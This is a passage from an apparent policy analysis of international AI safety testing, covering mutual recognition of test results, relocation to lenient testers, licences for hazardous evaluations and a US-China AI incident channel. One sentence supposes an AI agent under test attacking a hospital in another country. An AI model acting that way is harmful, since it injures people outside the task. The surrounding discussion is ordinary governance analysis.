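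Mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's test results, is common for other products. In the schemes of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, testing bodies review one another's work and countries may not repeat the tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on cross-border AI enforcement partly by whether their national accreditation body has signed an international recognition arrangement. That is a sensible start, but a country can be good at accrediting ordinary laboratories and still have nobody who knows how to draw out a model's hacking ability.

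Mutual recognition can also make relocation more attractive. If Germany had to accept a test from any member country, a developer could choose the most lenient tester, just as it might choose the least stringent of the EU's regulatory sandboxes. A ban on repeating tests would then prevent Germany from correcting an overly lenient result. In aviation, the American regulator supplements the international audits with its own assessments. AI regulators could keep the right to repeat a sample of one another's tests, which would cause some delay but much less than repeating them all.

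Governments would also have to trust one another with the models. In September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to check new models before British testers did. Britain could accept the American results, but it would lose an independent check by one of the world's most capable testing bodies.

A home government could issue multi-year licences for hazardous tests. Approved evaluators would have to screen their staff, keep logs and use a secure laboratory or simulated network, but could then start each test without a new application. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposed exemptions from export law and Britain's plan to authorise tests for illegal images follow the same approach. The licence would cover the test itself, whether or not the model ever goes on sale.

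The testing contractor in the earlier example saved $3.5m by moving, at a cost of $1.2m. That cost included $0.5m for a 10% chance of a $5m fine. Suppose a licence cut the cost of delay at home from $1.5m to $0.2m and left the safety requirements unchanged. Moving would then save $2.2m, which is still more than it costs. Now suppose that there were no licence, but that developers had to record where their evaluators worked, which raised the chance of catching the contractor to 35%. Moving would cost

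*0.7 + 0.35 × 5 = $2.45m*

and would still pay, because it would save $3.5m. With both measures in place, the contractor would stay.

Licences can favour established firms because a new evaluator may not be able to afford a secure laboratory. The industry already depends heavily on a few specialists. A government could help by paying for a laboratory that any approved evaluator could use. Without enough suitable laboratories at home, AI tests might still go abroad, as Walter Gilbert's insulin experiment did.

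### What governments had agreed by late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November.

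As announced, neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts what developers may do, so neither changes their incentive to move. The channel could still help victims. If an agent being tested in one country attacked a hospital in the other, officials might identify the source in days instead of months.

Scher and colleagues' plan would begin with modest steps of this kind, such as measures to build confidence and transparency, but their treaty would eventually need inspectors in American data centres. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China.

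Government testers, such as those in Britain and the EU, have mainly been trying to get access to models. That access helps them run tests, but a developer would save time only if governments also agreed to accept one another's results.
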